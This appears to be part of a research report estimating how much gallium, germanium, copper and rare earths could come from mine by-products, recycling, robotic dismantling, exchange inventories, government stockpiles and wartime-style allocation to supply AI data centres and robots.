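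The low percentages make recovery look easier than it probably is. The United States used about 30 tonnes of germanium in 2021. If less than 1% of the germanium its mines discard would meet that need, they must discard thousands of tonnes a year, most of it probably spread too thinly to be worth recovering. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports new mining, makes this objection in *U.S. Critical Mineral Security Cannot Rely On Mine Waste Alone*, comparing mine waste to garden soil, which also contains traces of many metals. But the institute also names gallium, germanium and tellurium as among the few metals that companies have recovered from such material, so the objection is weaker for gallium and germanium.

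Holley's team did not work out the cost of recovery at each mine. They say the next steps are to find out which minerals hold the wanted elements at the most promising sites, and then test ways of separating them. Holley compared the task to getting the salt out of bread dough. Isabel Barton, a geological engineer at the University of Arizona, told Grist she expects some by-products to be fairly simple to recover and others to be "heinously difficult". Mines would also need new processing equipment, and Kirshner quotes Holley as saying that the metals may not be valuable enough to justify the equipment without government incentives.

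Holley nonetheless expects by-product recovery to be much quicker than opening new mines, because existing mines already dig up and crush the ore. China's export controls, which began two years before the study appeared, offer a test of this.

### How producers responded to China's controls

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned exports of both to the United States. Gallium cost $240 per kilogram inside China in June 2023 and $420 by October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Prices rose more outside China. The IEA found that by spring 2026 gallium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, and germanium almost three times as much.

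| Average price per kilogram | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium metal, US imports | $277 | $432 | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| Germanium metal, Europe | $1,187 | $1,294 | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 |

The ban did not stop American companies from getting gallium. They imported about 25 tonnes in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before and more than the 19 tonnes they used. Since Japan and Russia together produced only about nine tonnes, most of it must have been recycled factory scrap, old inventories or Chinese metal that came through other countries.

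Germanium was harder to replace. American imports of the metal fell by two-thirds to 7 tonnes, although imports of germanium dioxide rose. China's total exports of germanium metal fell from about 37 tonnes in the first nine months of 2023 to 7.5 tonnes in the same months of 2025. A zinc mine in Tennessee that had also supplied germanium had been shut since November 2023, and it stayed shut even as the germanium price roughly tripled.

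In November 2025, China suspended the ban until 27 November 2026. Three days before the suspension was due to end, the commerce ministry extended it to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). Analysts linked the two-month extension to the timing of the wider trade truce (Alaska Native News, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). A separate ban on sales to American military users remains in force (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

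New gallium plants have been slow to appear. Companies have announced projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, but at the end of 2025, 28 months after the first controls, primary output outside China was no higher than in 2024. One of the larger projects is planned for Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia, according to AlCircle's *US gallium strategy*. The United States has produced no primary gallium since 1987. In November 2025, its Department of War awarded a company $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium and scandium from industrial waste.

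Producing more gallium would require little extra ore. The United States has only one working alumina refinery, but American plants refined about 1.1 million tonnes of bauxite in 2025, which contained about 54 tonnes of gallium, assuming an average grade. Recovering 35% of that gallium would cover the country's whole consumption.

Investors still have good reasons to hesitate. A plant that is profitable at European prices could lose money if China lifted its controls and the price fell towards the Chinese level, which is hard to predict when Beijing renews a suspension for two months at a time. According to the IEA, locating a critical-mineral refining plant outside the dominant producing country adds 20% to more than 150% to construction costs and about 50% to operating costs. Only one or two specialised companies supply equipment for making ultra-pure gallium.

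Zinc and lead smelters could recover germanium, but the fees they charge for treating ore have turned negative, as copper smelters' fees have. This gives them more reason to sell by-products, but smelters outside China may close before they can install the equipment to recover germanium.

### How much gallium data centres would need

The IEA's estimates of data-centre demand for gallium in 2030 vary slightly. The summary of *Energy and AI* gives over 10% of today's supply, while its chapter on energy security gives up to 10%. The Oregon Group's investor newsletter *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* cites the same report for a figure of 11% of total demand in 2024. If demand that year equalled primary production, that would be about 93 tonnes.

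Existing plants could supply that several times over. They could make about 800 tonnes a year more than they did in 2025, so if other buyers' use stayed constant, data-centre demand could double three more times after 2030 before the plants reached full capacity. Those doublings would take three years if demand doubled annually, or about ten at the recent growth rate of data-centre construction. Adding enough circuits to recover a quarter of the gallium in bauxite would allow nearly two more doublings, and recovering half would allow about three. Other buyers could also free up some gallium by switching to other materials. Silicon already competes with gallium arsenide in solar cells, for instance, although many military devices have no good alternative.

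A builder without access to Chinese gallium would run short much sooner. Plants outside China have a nominal capacity of 120 tonnes a year, not much more than the 93 tonnes the data centres would need. Most of that capacity is in countries that no longer produce gallium, including Ukraine, as well as Germany and Hungary, which stopped about a decade ago. The owners may not be able to restart these plants quickly, if at all.

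A single large alumina refinery could make up the difference. One near Collie in Western Australia can produce 4.7 million tonnes of alumina a year, from ore that would contain about 470 tonnes of gallium at the average grade. Recovering a fifth of that would supply all 93 tonnes, but it would raise world output by a tenth and might lower the price enough to make the investment unprofitable. A long-term contract at a fixed price would remove that risk. At the 2025 American import price, 93 tonnes would cost an AI company about $54 million a year, less than 0.02% of what the leading technology companies invested in 2025.

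## Copper already in buildings, grids and machines

More than half of all the copper ever mined is still in use. S&P Global estimates this stock at over 450 million tonnes, or about sixteen years of world demand at the 2025 rate. 1% of the stock would supply four years of data-centre construction at today's pace.

Very little of this copper becomes available in any one year. S&P estimates that products containing about 8.4 million tonnes, less than 2% of the stock, reached the end of their lives in 2025, and that recyclers recovered about half. The 4.2 million tonnes they did not recover was nearly four times what data centres used that year.

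### Estimating the stock

Nobody can count the copper inside the world's walls and motors, so researchers work it out from production records. Glöser, Soulier and Tercero Espinoza (2013), in *Dynamic Analysis of Global Copper Flows*, took figures for 1910 to 2010 and divided each year's copper among 17 types of product. They gave each type an average lifetime, with a bell-shaped spread around it. The copper leaving use in year t is then

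**outflow(t) = sum over earlier years u of inflow(u) × p(t − u),**

where p(a) is the share of products that wear out at age a. Each year the stock grows by the inflow minus the outflow.

By this estimate, about 350 million tonnes of copper were in use in 2010, and another 200 million were in landfills, abandoned or otherwise lost. Products lasted just over 25 years on average, but the copper in use was only about 14 years old on average because people had bought so much of it recently. *The promise and limits of Urban Mining* (Tercero Espinoza, Rostek and colleagues, 2020) puts the stock in use at about 450 million tonnes in 2018. New products added 24 million tonnes that year, and discarded products removed 13 million. At that pace, the stock would have passed 500 million tonnes by 2025. Recycling cannot replace mining while demand grows, because today's scrap comes from products made decades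 ago, when the world used much less copper. Recovering all the copper in products discarded in 2018 would have met only about half of that year's demand.

The amount of copper leaving use each year is much less certain than the amount in use. The International Copper Association's *Stocks and Flows*, which uses the same model, estimates that 13.7 million tonnes left use in 2020 and that recyclers collected 5.9 million tonnes of it. S&P's estimate of the copper leaving use in 2025 is nearly 40% lower. S&P counts only copper that "becomes recoverable", so it may leave out things like buried cables.

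Part of the lost copper is also an artefact of how researchers estimate it. They calculate how much copper people have thrown away, subtract what recyclers report, and count the rest as lost. If products last longer than the model assumes, some of that copper is still in use. Glöser and colleagues found that changing the assumed lifetimes by 15% either way would shift their estimated recycling rate of 45% by about five percentage points.

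### What better collection could add

S&P expects the copper recovery rate to rise from 50% to 66% by 2040. If recyclers had already reached 66% in 2025, they would have supplied another 1.3 million tonnes, slightly more than data centres used. Recovering everything would have added 4.2 million tonnes. If data centres got all of that extra copper, their use could double 2.3 times, which would take a little over two years if it doubled annually. Based on the International Copper Association's figures, the unrecovered copper comes to 7.8 million tonnes, but recovering all of it would still allow only three doublings.

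Recyclers will also have more scrap to process. S&P forecasts that 15.7 million tonnes of copper will reach the end of its life in 2040, and that recyclers will recover 10.4 million of it. Nearly 60% of the increase in recovered copper would happen even if the recovery rate stayed at 50%, because people bought more copper in the 2000s and 2010s than before.

Different kinds of waste lose copper at different stages. The table gives averages for 2000–2010 from Glöser and colleagues.

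| Source of old scrap | Share collected | Share of that recovered | Recovered overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 72% | 90% | 65% |
| Industrial equipment, non-electrical | 68% | 74% | 50% |
| Vehicles | 91% | 54% | 49% |
| Industrial equipment, electrical | 66% | 69% | 46% |
| Electronics and appliances | 63% | 54% | 34% |
| Household rubbish | 5% | 20% | 1% |

Scrapyards receive nearly every old car but lose almost half of its copper. Most yards shred the whole car, and some of the copper ends up as an impurity in the recycled steel. Taking the car apart first would save more copper but costs too much. Tercero Espinoza and colleagues describe a Swiss study of the electronic units that control a car's brakes. A worker needs about 13 minutes to remove one, whatever it weighs, and workers do this for only about 10% of cars. Manufacturers have cut the weight of the older type of unit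 from 6.2 kg to 2.5 kg, so each removal now yields less metal.

The difficulty with copper in buildings and grids is getting to it. The United States has 35 times as much end-of-life copper as it recycles in a year, according to MM Markets' *Executive Summary and Technical Appendix* (2025), a study for the recycling industry. The largest identifiable part is wiring and cable that owners have left in place, stockpiled or abandoned. This is the most attractive part to recover because nobody is using it, but removing installed cable means digging up streets or opening walls. Landfills hold about another 140 million tonnes worldwide, mixed with so much other rubbish that recyclers recover almost none of it.

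Smelting and refining capacity looks like less of an obstacle. The purest old scrap, such as busbars, can be made into new products without refining, as McKinsey's *Chasing the lost copper* explains. Dirtier scrap needs smelting. The consultancy Project Blue expects plants outside China to be able to process 5.8 million tonnes of scrap a year by 2030, about 1.2 million more than in 2024. Ordinary refineries ran at 78.5% of capacity in the first nine months of 2026, according to Copper Study Group figures in the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Мировое производство рафинированной меди за девять месяцев выросло на 1,4%* (2026). That implies nearly 8 million tonnes of idle capacity a year, though not all of it suits scrap and it is unevenly spread. The United States had no smelter for copper scrap in 2020, but the German company Aurubis opened one in Georgia in 2025.

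### How scrap supply responds to price

S&P says the supply of scrap responds more to price than the supply of mined copper does, because scrapyards work harder when prices are high. It adds that scrapyards can do little in the short term, because they depend on what people are throwing away.

Fu, Ueland and Olivetti (2017), in *Econometric modeling of recycled copper supply*, are more pessimistic. They fitted a statistical model to past supply and found that it followed economic activity, while the copper price had only a limited effect. The supply of high-quality scrap rose 2.1% for each 1% rise in industrial production, and the supply of lower-quality scrap rose 1.4% for each 1% rise in world GDP. They thought subsidies would work best on low-quality scrap but might not achieve much even there. Fastmarkets' *Copper recycling must accelerate to meet green energy demand, IEA says* reports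 the IEA's finding that copper scrap use has been on a plateau since 2015. This fits their view, since prices moved a good deal in those years.

Record prices in 2026 did not speed up the growth of refined copper output from scrap. It rose 3.8% in the first nine months, compared with about 6% in the first ten months of 2025, as reported in Informist's *Global copper market surplus narrows to 122,000 tn in Jan-Oct*. Output from ore rose 0.9% in the same nine months of 2026, and scrap supplied about half of the total increase. In April, the Copper Study Group cited higher output from scrap as one reason for changing its 2026 forecast from a deficit to a surplus, according to Reuters' *Global refined copper market to swing to surplus in 2026, group says* (2026). These figures include some factory offcuts and exclude scrap that goes straight into new products, so they are only a rough guide to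 old scrap.

If a 1% rise in the copper price increases old-scrap supply by 0.2%, a tripling of the price would increase it by about 25%, or a million tonnes a year. That would help, but it would not cover a single doubling of data centres' copper demand.

### What cheap robot labour would change

Robots can already dismantle some electronics. Apple's Daisy, which takes iPhones apart, could handle up to 200 phones an hour when Apple introduced it in 2018, and Apple later gave its capacity as 1.2 million a year. Apple estimated that 100,000 phones would yield 710 kg of copper, 0.97 kg of gold and 11 kg of rare earths.

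Those numbers work out at 1.4 kg of copper an hour, worth about $17 at $12,000 a tonne. One Daisy working at full capacity would recover 8.5 tonnes a year. A one-gigawatt data centre needs about 35,000 tonnes, so supplying it would take about 4,000 Daisies running for a year and nearly five billion phones. Phones are worth dismantling for their gold, which Tercero Espinoza and colleagues put at three-quarters of the value of the metal in them.

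Daisy also handles only certain iPhone models. Nobody has yet shown that a general-purpose robot can strip wiring from old cars and buildings cheaply at scale, so the estimates below are inference. With labour at $30 an hour, the 13 minutes needed to remove a brake-control unit cost $6.50. A robot that worked as quickly for $2 an hour would cut that to 43 cents, giving scrapyards good reason to dismantle cars before shredding them. If they then lost no more copper than recyclers of building waste do, they would recover 82% of the copper in old vehicles instead of 49%. For electronics and appliances, the share would rise from 34% to 57%. Collection would be the main remaining problem, and cheap robot labour could help there too by sorting household rubbish or pulling disused cables out of ducts.

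Robots would not make products wear out sooner, so once recyclers recovered nearly everything people discarded, more robots would add almost nothing to the supply of scrap. Cheap labour also makes repair cheaper, which would keep old products in use longer and reduce that supply.

### Scrapping things early

A builder who wanted more old copper than people were discarding would have to buy working goods and break them up. The American "Cash for Clunkers" programme of 2009 is a rough precedent. The government paid owners $3,500 or $4,500 to trade in an old vehicle for a new one that used less fuel, and dealers had to destroy the old engines. The programme took some 677,000 vehicles off the road in about two months and cost nearly $3 billion.

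The old vehicles contained about 17,000 tonnes of copper, assuming 25 kg each. At the average recovery rate for old vehicles, recyclers would have recovered about 8,000 tonnes, a quarter of what a one-gigawatt data centre needs. The programme was an expensive way to get copper, but its purpose was to sell cars and save fuel. More important for a buildout, every owner had to take a new vehicle in exchange. If the new vehicles contained as much copper as the old ones, making them used about twice as much as recyclers would have recovered.

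Early scrapping therefore frees metal only if people go without what they give up. Breaking up an extra 1% of the in-use stock each year would release 4.5 million tonnes of copper, of which recyclers would recover about 2.3 million at today's rate. The recovered copper would be twice what data centres use, but each year people would lose one in every hundred cables, transformers, motors and water pipes. Some losses would hurt less than others. A household with two cars could manage with one, and offices that AI had emptied would not need their wiring. Organisers of American scrap drives in the Second World War also asked households for goods they could spare. But much of the copper is in grids and factories that the buildout needs.

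Keeping goods longer can save more copper than scrapping them sooner for recycling. Tercero Espinoza and colleagues describe two scenarios for China in 2100, both with 650 million tonnes of copper in use. With today's product lifetimes, new products need 25 million tonnes a year and discarded ones contain 23 million. With much longer lifetimes, the figures are 16 million and 14 million. If recyclers recovered half of the discarded copper, China would need 13.5 million tonnes a year from other sources with today's lifetimes and 9 million with the longer ones. So cheap repair robots might free more copper for data centres than cheap dismantling robots would.

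### Magnets in old electronics

Recyclers recover hardly any of the rare earths in discarded magnets. A smartphone contains less than half a gram of magnet. Manufacturers often glue magnets in place, and the magnets break easily and stick to any steel nearby, including the recycler's machines. Tercero Espinoza and colleagues note that the few plants that process old magnets are mostly in China and Southeast Asia, where they process offcuts from magnet factories between deliveries of old scrap. Based on Apple's estimate for Daisy, its iPhone disassembly robot, recyclers would need about 9,000 iPhones to get the rare earths for one humanoid robot.

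Old hard drives are a better source, since each contains several grams of magnet and data centres discard them in bulk. In April 2025 the drive maker Western Digital, Microsoft and two recycling companies reported recovering about 90% of the rare earths in a trial on about 23 tonnes of shredded drives and other data-centre parts, using a process that dissolves the magnets without acid. The chemistry therefore works on shredded drives, but the quantities are small. If magnets made up 2% of the material, the trial recovered enough rare earths for about 130 humanoids.

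Electric cars contain much larger magnets. Those in the cars sold in 2025 are enough for 9.3 million humanoids, but if the cars last fifteen years, the magnets will not reach scrapyards until about 2040. If robot makers built 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled their output every year, they would need that much magnet material annually by about 2034.

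## Government stockpiles and warehouse inventories

Copper in a warehouse is much easier to use than copper inside a wall, because somebody has already refined it and the owner usually means to sell it. But there is far less of it. Buildings, grids and machines contain more than 450 million tonnes of copper. The three main metal exchanges held about 1.11 million tonnes on 4 December 2026, according to *资金大撤离！“铜博士”，净多头头寸回撤80%* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报.

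### Who holds metal, and who publishes the figures

Exchange stocks are the easiest to follow because the exchanges in New York (COMEX), London (LME) and Shanghai license warehouses and regularly report how much metal is in them. Some of that metal is not for sale. COMEX counts copper as "registered" only once its owner has made it available for delivery against a futures contract, an agreement to trade at a set price on a later date. The Vault Report's *COMEX Registered Copper* (2026) gives a registered stock of 477,500 short tons (433,000 tonnes) on 27 August.

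Traders, smelters and cable makers also keep their own stocks, and few disclose the amounts. Exchanges don't count copper at sea, though it appears in shipping records. The United States imported about 214,000 tonnes of refined copper by sea in October 2026, so if the average voyage took four weeks, nearly 200,000 tonnes were on the way at any time.

The United States publishes annual limits on purchases and sales for its defence stockpile. Japan publishes stockpile targets but not the tonnage of each metal, and China publishes neither.

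### How the threat of a tariff moved copper to America

In February 2025 the American government began investigating whether copper imports threatened national security, a legal step towards a tariff. 东方财富网's *百万吨铜涌入！关税预期下 COMEX库存刷新百年纪录* (2026) dates the rush of copper into the country from then. In July 2025 President Trump put tariffs on pipes, wiring and other semi-finished products but exempted refined copper. *White House copper tariff plan stalls amid affordability concerns, sources say* (Renshaw and Scheyder, 2026) reported that the White House was still undecided about a 15% tariff on refined copper from January 2027, rising to 30% in 2028.

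Traders wanted their copper in the United States before any tariff began. More than 200,000 tonnes arrived in July 2026, at the time the highest monthly figure in shipping records going back to 2014. In August the COMEX price at one point exceeded London's by more than $700 a tonne.

SMM's *The U.S. Copper Tariff Trade Is Fading* (2026) gives figures for all three exchanges, converted here to tonnes.

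| Exchange | Earlier stock | Late September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| COMEX | 290,000 (September 2025) | 700,000 |
| LME | 400,000 (April 2026) | 250,000 |
| Shanghai | 359,000 (end of March 2026) | 47,000 |

By 4 December COMEX copper stocks had reached 736,000 tonnes, about two-thirds of the total for the three exchanges. Estimates of how much more copper is in the country vary. 证券时报 cites Wall Street forecasts of about a million tonnes outside the exchange's warehouses. *Trump tariff threat built a US copper mountain* (Smith, 2026) put all American stocks at more than a million tonnes in October.

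The loss affected Chinese buyers most. They normally pay $40 to $80 a tonne above the London price for imported copper, and this premium had not passed $160 in the previous decade. On 19 November it rose above $500, and in early December it was still around $400.

The tariff was one of several causes. Shanghai stocks usually peak around March, after the Lunar New Year holiday, and then fall. SMM also cites a shortage of scrap and restocking by factories before the autumn holidays. Even a $500 premium was only about 4% of the copper price.

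### Why the copper stayed in America

All this happened while the world was producing more refined copper than it used. A surplus doesn't help a Chinese cable factory if the spare copper is in an American warehouse and the copper's owner has a reason to keep it there.

The possible tariff gave owners a reason to keep copper in the country. At a copper price of $12,300 a tonne, a 15% tariff would add about $1,850 to the cost of importing a tonne. Copper already in the country would escape the tariff, so its owner could charge up to that much more. If an owner saw a one-in-four chance of the tariff, that possible gain would be worth about $460 a tonne, more than the premium of about $400, before freight, that shipping the copper to China in early December would have earned.

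Futures prices showed the same split between the two markets. On COMEX in late September, copper for later delivery cost more than copper for immediate delivery, and the difference helps to pay for storage. In London, copper for immediate delivery cost more, a sign that buyers there were short of metal.

The incentive weakened after the American elections in November, when traders began to think a tariff was less likely. By the end of the month COMEX copper was $114 a tonne cheaper than London copper, and seaborne imports had fallen by almost half to 111,000 tonnes. MiningMX reported that logistics companies were getting enquiries about exporting some of the stockpile.

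The episode is useful evidence about how copper gets reallocated. In under 15 months, traders added about 445,000 tonnes of copper to COMEX warehouses, as much as data centres worldwide use in five months. They used no public money and expected to gain a few hundred dollars a tonne. AI companies could afford to pay far more. SMM calls the result a de facto strategic reserve, but the government doesn't own the copper and the traders can sell it to anyone.

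### Thirteen days or eleven months

The size of a stock can be measured in days of supply, which is the stock divided by yearly use, times 365. The table shows each stock in days of the world's 2025 use, 28 million tonnes, and in months of the 1.1 million tonnes that S&P Global attributes to data centres that year.

| Stock | Tonnes | World use | Data-centre use |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMEX, 4 December 2026 | 736,000 | 10 days | 8 months |
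| A round million | 1,000,000 | 13 days | 11 months |
| All three exchanges | 1,113,000 | 15 days | 12 months |
| COMEX plus a million off-exchange | 1,736,000 | 23 days | 19 months |

A million tonnes would therefore barely help the world economy in a long shortage, but it could supply data centres for most of a year. It would cost $12.3 billion at $12,300 a tonne, but the purchase would raise the price and deprive other buyers of the reserve they rely on when a smelter breaks down or a ship is late.

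The million tonnes would last longer if builders used it only for growth. Suppose they go on buying their present amount, u0, from the market every year and take everything above that from a stock S. If their use doubles every T years, the stock lasts t years, where

**S = u0 × [(T / ln 2) × (2^(t/T) − 1) − t].**

The first term in the square brackets is their total use over t years, and the second subtracts what they buy as usual. If S is one million tonnes and u0 is 1.1 million, the stock lasts about 16 months if use doubles every year. It lasts about two years and eight months if use doubles every 3.3 years, the recent pace of data-centre construction.

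The same stock would be less useful later, when demand is higher. After three doublings, data centres would need 8.8 million tonnes a year, so a million tonnes would supply them for 41 days.

### The American reserves

The oldest American reserve is the National Defense Stockpile, which dates from a 1939 law. The law limits it to national defence and forbids using it for economic or budgetary purposes. Starting in the 1990s, the government sold most of its Cold War holdings, including nearly all the copper. By 2023 the remaining materials were worth about $1 billion. In 2025 Congress provided $2 billion to buy more.

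The Pentagon now wants much larger stockpiles, and on 30 September 2026 it established FORTRESS America, a programme to store minerals, fuel and munitions inside the country in case an enemy sabotages factories and power grids. Lin (2026) argues in *'On par with what the DoD pursued during the Cold War'* that money alone will not fill it quickly. The United States has not mined tungsten commercially since 2015, and Lin expects a $2 billion tungsten deal to take years to make a difference. The IEA found that tungsten prices had risen sixfold by spring 2026.

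Magnets are even scarcer. American demand for the most common type of rare-earth magnet was about 48,000 tonnes in 2025, and domestic producers supplied 300 tonnes, enough for just over two days. A shortage forced Ford to idle a Chicago plant for a week that May. A 60-day reserve would hold about 7,900 tonnes, enough for 2.4 million humanoid robots, or around 150 times the number built worldwide in 2025.

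Project Vault, formally the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve, is for civilian industry. Trump announced it in February 2026. It is meant to give manufacturers stable access to raw materials when markets are disrupted, according to *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?* by EXIM, the government's export credit bank. EXIM approved a loan of up to $10 billion, the largest in its history. Private investors are to provide $1.67 billion, according to Global Trade Review's *Critical mineral stockpile project wins ‘largest ever’ US Exim loan*, though most accounts round this to $2 billion.

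A partnership of manufacturers and investors runs the reserve. The manufacturers choose the minerals, pay fees in advance and withdraw set amounts each year (Fortnam, 2026, *Project Vault Sends Positive Signals To Stakeholders But They Want More Details*; Global Trade Review). In traditional stockpiles, by contrast, officials forecast what the country will need (IEA, 2026, *US Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve*). Three trading companies, Hartree, Traxys and Mercuria, were appointed to buy the metal. Some of it may come from China because no other country yet produces enough, according to CSIS's *Project Vault*.

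*U.S. Launches $12 Billion 'Project Vault' Critical Minerals Reserve*, on the news site Particle.news, lists Google, the optical-fibre maker Corning and the power-equipment maker GE Vernova among the reserve's members. If that is right, parts of the AI industry already have a claim on the reserve. The page also gives a target of 60 days' supply and lists rare earths, gallium and cobalt among the materials.

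Project Vault has so far made more progress in arranging money than in acquiring minerals. Baskaran (2026), in *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution*, reported in September that Mercuria and the mining company Glencore were committing $1 billion to buy and store minerals. Jamasmie (2026), in *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry*, reported that in October the project was preparing another $1 billion in loans for industry.

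The full $12 billion would buy a little under a million tonnes of copper. Spent on rare earths instead, it could cover a year of the world's NdPr at February 2026 prices, but buying that much would certainly raise the price. Defence companies have already warned that the reserve could drive up the prices of scarce materials (MiningMX, *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn*, 2026).

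### Japan and China

Japan has kept a reserve of rare metals since 1983. The state agency JOGMEC holds most of it, and companies hold the rest. The standard target is 60 days of national consumption, and in 2020 the government allowed up to 180 days for metals whose supply looked politically risky.

Japan imported 13 tonnes of dysprosium in the first half of 2026, down from about 72 tonnes in the same period a year earlier. If Japanese factories normally use what they import, a 60-day reserve would have held about 24 tonnes, enough to cover 40% of the shortfall. A 180-day reserve would have covered all of it. About 420,000 humanoid robots could be built with 24 tonnes of dysprosium.

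China's National Food and Strategic Reserves Administration keeps its holdings secret. Outside estimates of its copper have reached about two million tonnes, but they are guesses. In 2021 it sold about 110,000 tonnes of copper in four auctions to bring prices down, and let only processors and manufacturers bid. That was less than two days of world use, though it would supply data centres for more than a month. For a buildout, the restriction on bidders matters more than the quantity, because it shows that Beijing can choose which factories get the metal.

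### From storage to the factory

A reserve helps only if factories can use the metal in its stored form. Copper cathode is convenient because any wire-rod mill can melt it, although a data centre still needs the mill, a cable factory and a transformer maker. Rare-earth oxide is less useful to a country without plants to turn it into metal and magnets. Ordinary refined gallium needs further purification before chip makers can use it. Storing finished magnets avoids the shortage of magnet factories, but stockpilers have to guess years ahead which sizes and heat grades robot makers will want.

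A government also has to replace what it releases. If it sold a million tonnes of copper and refilled the reserve over three years, it would have to buy about 333,000 tonnes a year, nearly a third of what data centres used in 2025. If the buildout were still growing, the government would be competing for copper with the builders it had supplied, probably at a higher price.

Filling a reserve is much cheaper before a shortage. The IEA estimates that countries other than the dominant supplier could stockpile 11 high-risk materials at a net cost of less than $900 million a year.

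### Release and refusal

A government could open its reserves to speed up the buildout. The American president can order releases from the defence stockpile if national defence requires them. The White House would probably find it easy to argue that some AI data centres and robots qualify, but the stockpile holds too little to supply many of them. Project Vault's members can draw on their own allocations without showing that national defence requires it.

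A government that opposed the buildout could refuse to release its stockpiles or buy more metal for them. This would do little by itself to restrict copper, because annual production is many times larger than any known stockpile. The copper in COMEX warehouses is also privately owned, so the US government would need export controls or compulsory orders to decide who gets it. Withholding dysprosium or terbium could do more harm, because robot makers outside China have few other suppliers. China can already withhold both by refusing export licences, regardless of how much it has stockpiled.

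## American metal supply in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the American government moved most of the country's copper and aluminium, and more than half of its steel, from civilian goods to weapons, ships and military supplies within about three years. It also drew on stockpiles. The table shows who received the metal in 1944. Most American exports that year were Lend-Lease aid to allies.

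| Metal product, 1944 | Armed forces and merchant shipbuilding | Exports | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Brass-mill copper (mostly for ammunition) | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| Copper wire | 58% | 11% | 31% |
| Copper castings | 69% | 2% | 29% |
| Alloy steel | 75% | 6% | 19% |
| Carbon steel | 55% | 10% | 35% |

The military share of all copper products was about 77% by tonnage. Households received less than the last column shows, because it includes railways, farms and power companies, which the war effort also needed.

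### From priority ratings to ration tickets

The government found a workable way to share out metal on its third attempt. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the first failed. Officials gave each military contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to complete A-1 contracts before A-2 contracts, and so on. An official who gave a low rating risked blame if the goods arrived late, so A-1 ratings multiplied. Contractors could rate their own orders to suppliers, and they also gave many of them A-1 ratings. In November 1941 the government split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added higher ones. The ratings determined which order a steel mill filled first, but did not keep total orders within the supply of steel.

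In January 1942 President Roosevelt set up the War Production Board to run the war economy. Under its Production Requirements Plan, the board asked manufacturers to report their contracts and inventories, then decided how much of each material each one could buy. The board had too few staff to make so many decisions. The plan failed, and Time magazine blamed red tape.

The Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942, was much simpler. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, in the forms and shapes listed in the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942), and worked in five steps:

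1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Navy, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed. There were seven of these agencies at first and fourteen by August 1943, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943).
2. The board compared the requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
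4. The contractors passed allotment numbers, in effect ration tickets, to their suppliers along with their orders.
5. The mills honoured the tickets and reported their shipments to the board.

Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Companies that made common parts for many customers applied directly to the board.

For the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 17.8 million tonnes of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply. The board allotted 15.3 million, still about 10% more than it expected the mills to make, possibly to push them to produce as much as they could.

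Many historians credited the plan with the jump in munitions output from about $32 billion in 1942 to $56 billion in 1943, at constant prices. Landon-Lane and Rockoff disagree, because the plan became compulsory only in July 1943, when monthly output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. In their statistical tests, growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after the attack on Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943. They also found that the agencies handed on only 93% of the carbon steel they received in the third quarter of 1943, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. They argue that output was slow to rise mainly because new factories took time to build.

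Their evidence strongly suggests that the plan did not cause the production boom. It doesn't show that metal would have reached the arms factories without government orders, since Washington had already stopped many civilian uses by the time the plan began. Some evidence also suggests that the plan helped. Iron castings for engines and trucks, which the plan did not cover, were short throughout 1944, and unfilled orders piled up as they had for steel before the plan.

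### What civilians gave up

Carmakers stopped building civilian cars in February 1942, after making more than three million the year before, and did not resume until 1945. Consumer spending on durable goods, such as cars and refrigerators, fell from $6.0 billion in 1941 to $2.3 billion in 1944, at 1939 prices. Total consumer spending fell by only 2%, because people spent more on services and other things that needed less metal.

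Most households could manage for three years without a new car because their old one still ran. A ten-year ban would have been much harder to bear.

### Treasury silver and steel cents

The Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced uranium for the atomic bomb with machines called calutrons, which used magnetic fields to separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238. Their electromagnets needed thousands of tonnes of conductor when copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the plant 14,700 short tons (13,300 tonnes) of silver, which Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* values at $600 million.

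The physicist Cameron Reed writes in *Bullion to B-fields* that contractors melted down the bars between October 1942 and September 1944 and made them into magnet coils and busbars. Y-12's *Ivory (soap) Flakes and historic artifacts* reports that silver windings went into about half of the "Alpha" buildings, which did the first stage of separation, and two of the "Beta" buildings, which did the second. The government also lent silver for busbars in aluminium plants, where very large currents flow through the smelting cells.

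Silver conducts electricity about 6% better than copper but is denser, so replacing a tonne of copper takes about 1.1 tonnes of silver. The Oak Ridge loan therefore saved about 12,000 tonnes of copper, or three days of American consumption in 1942. That is about a third of the copper in a one-gigawatt data centre today.

At Y-12's valuation, the silver was worth about 180 times as much per kilogram as copper. Using it made sense because the government already owned it, it was sitting idle in vaults, and using it in magnet windings would not consume it. Y-12 returned all but 67 tons after the war and kept the rest until 1970 for separating medical isotopes. *Manhattan Project*, an article by Myers for coin collectors, puts the final loss at 0.036%, which would be about five tons.

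The steel cent saved even less copper. In 1943 the Mint made about 1.1 billion cents from zinc-coated steel instead of bronze. Each bronze cent contained nearly 3 grams of copper, so the change saved about 3,200 tonnes, less than a day's consumption.

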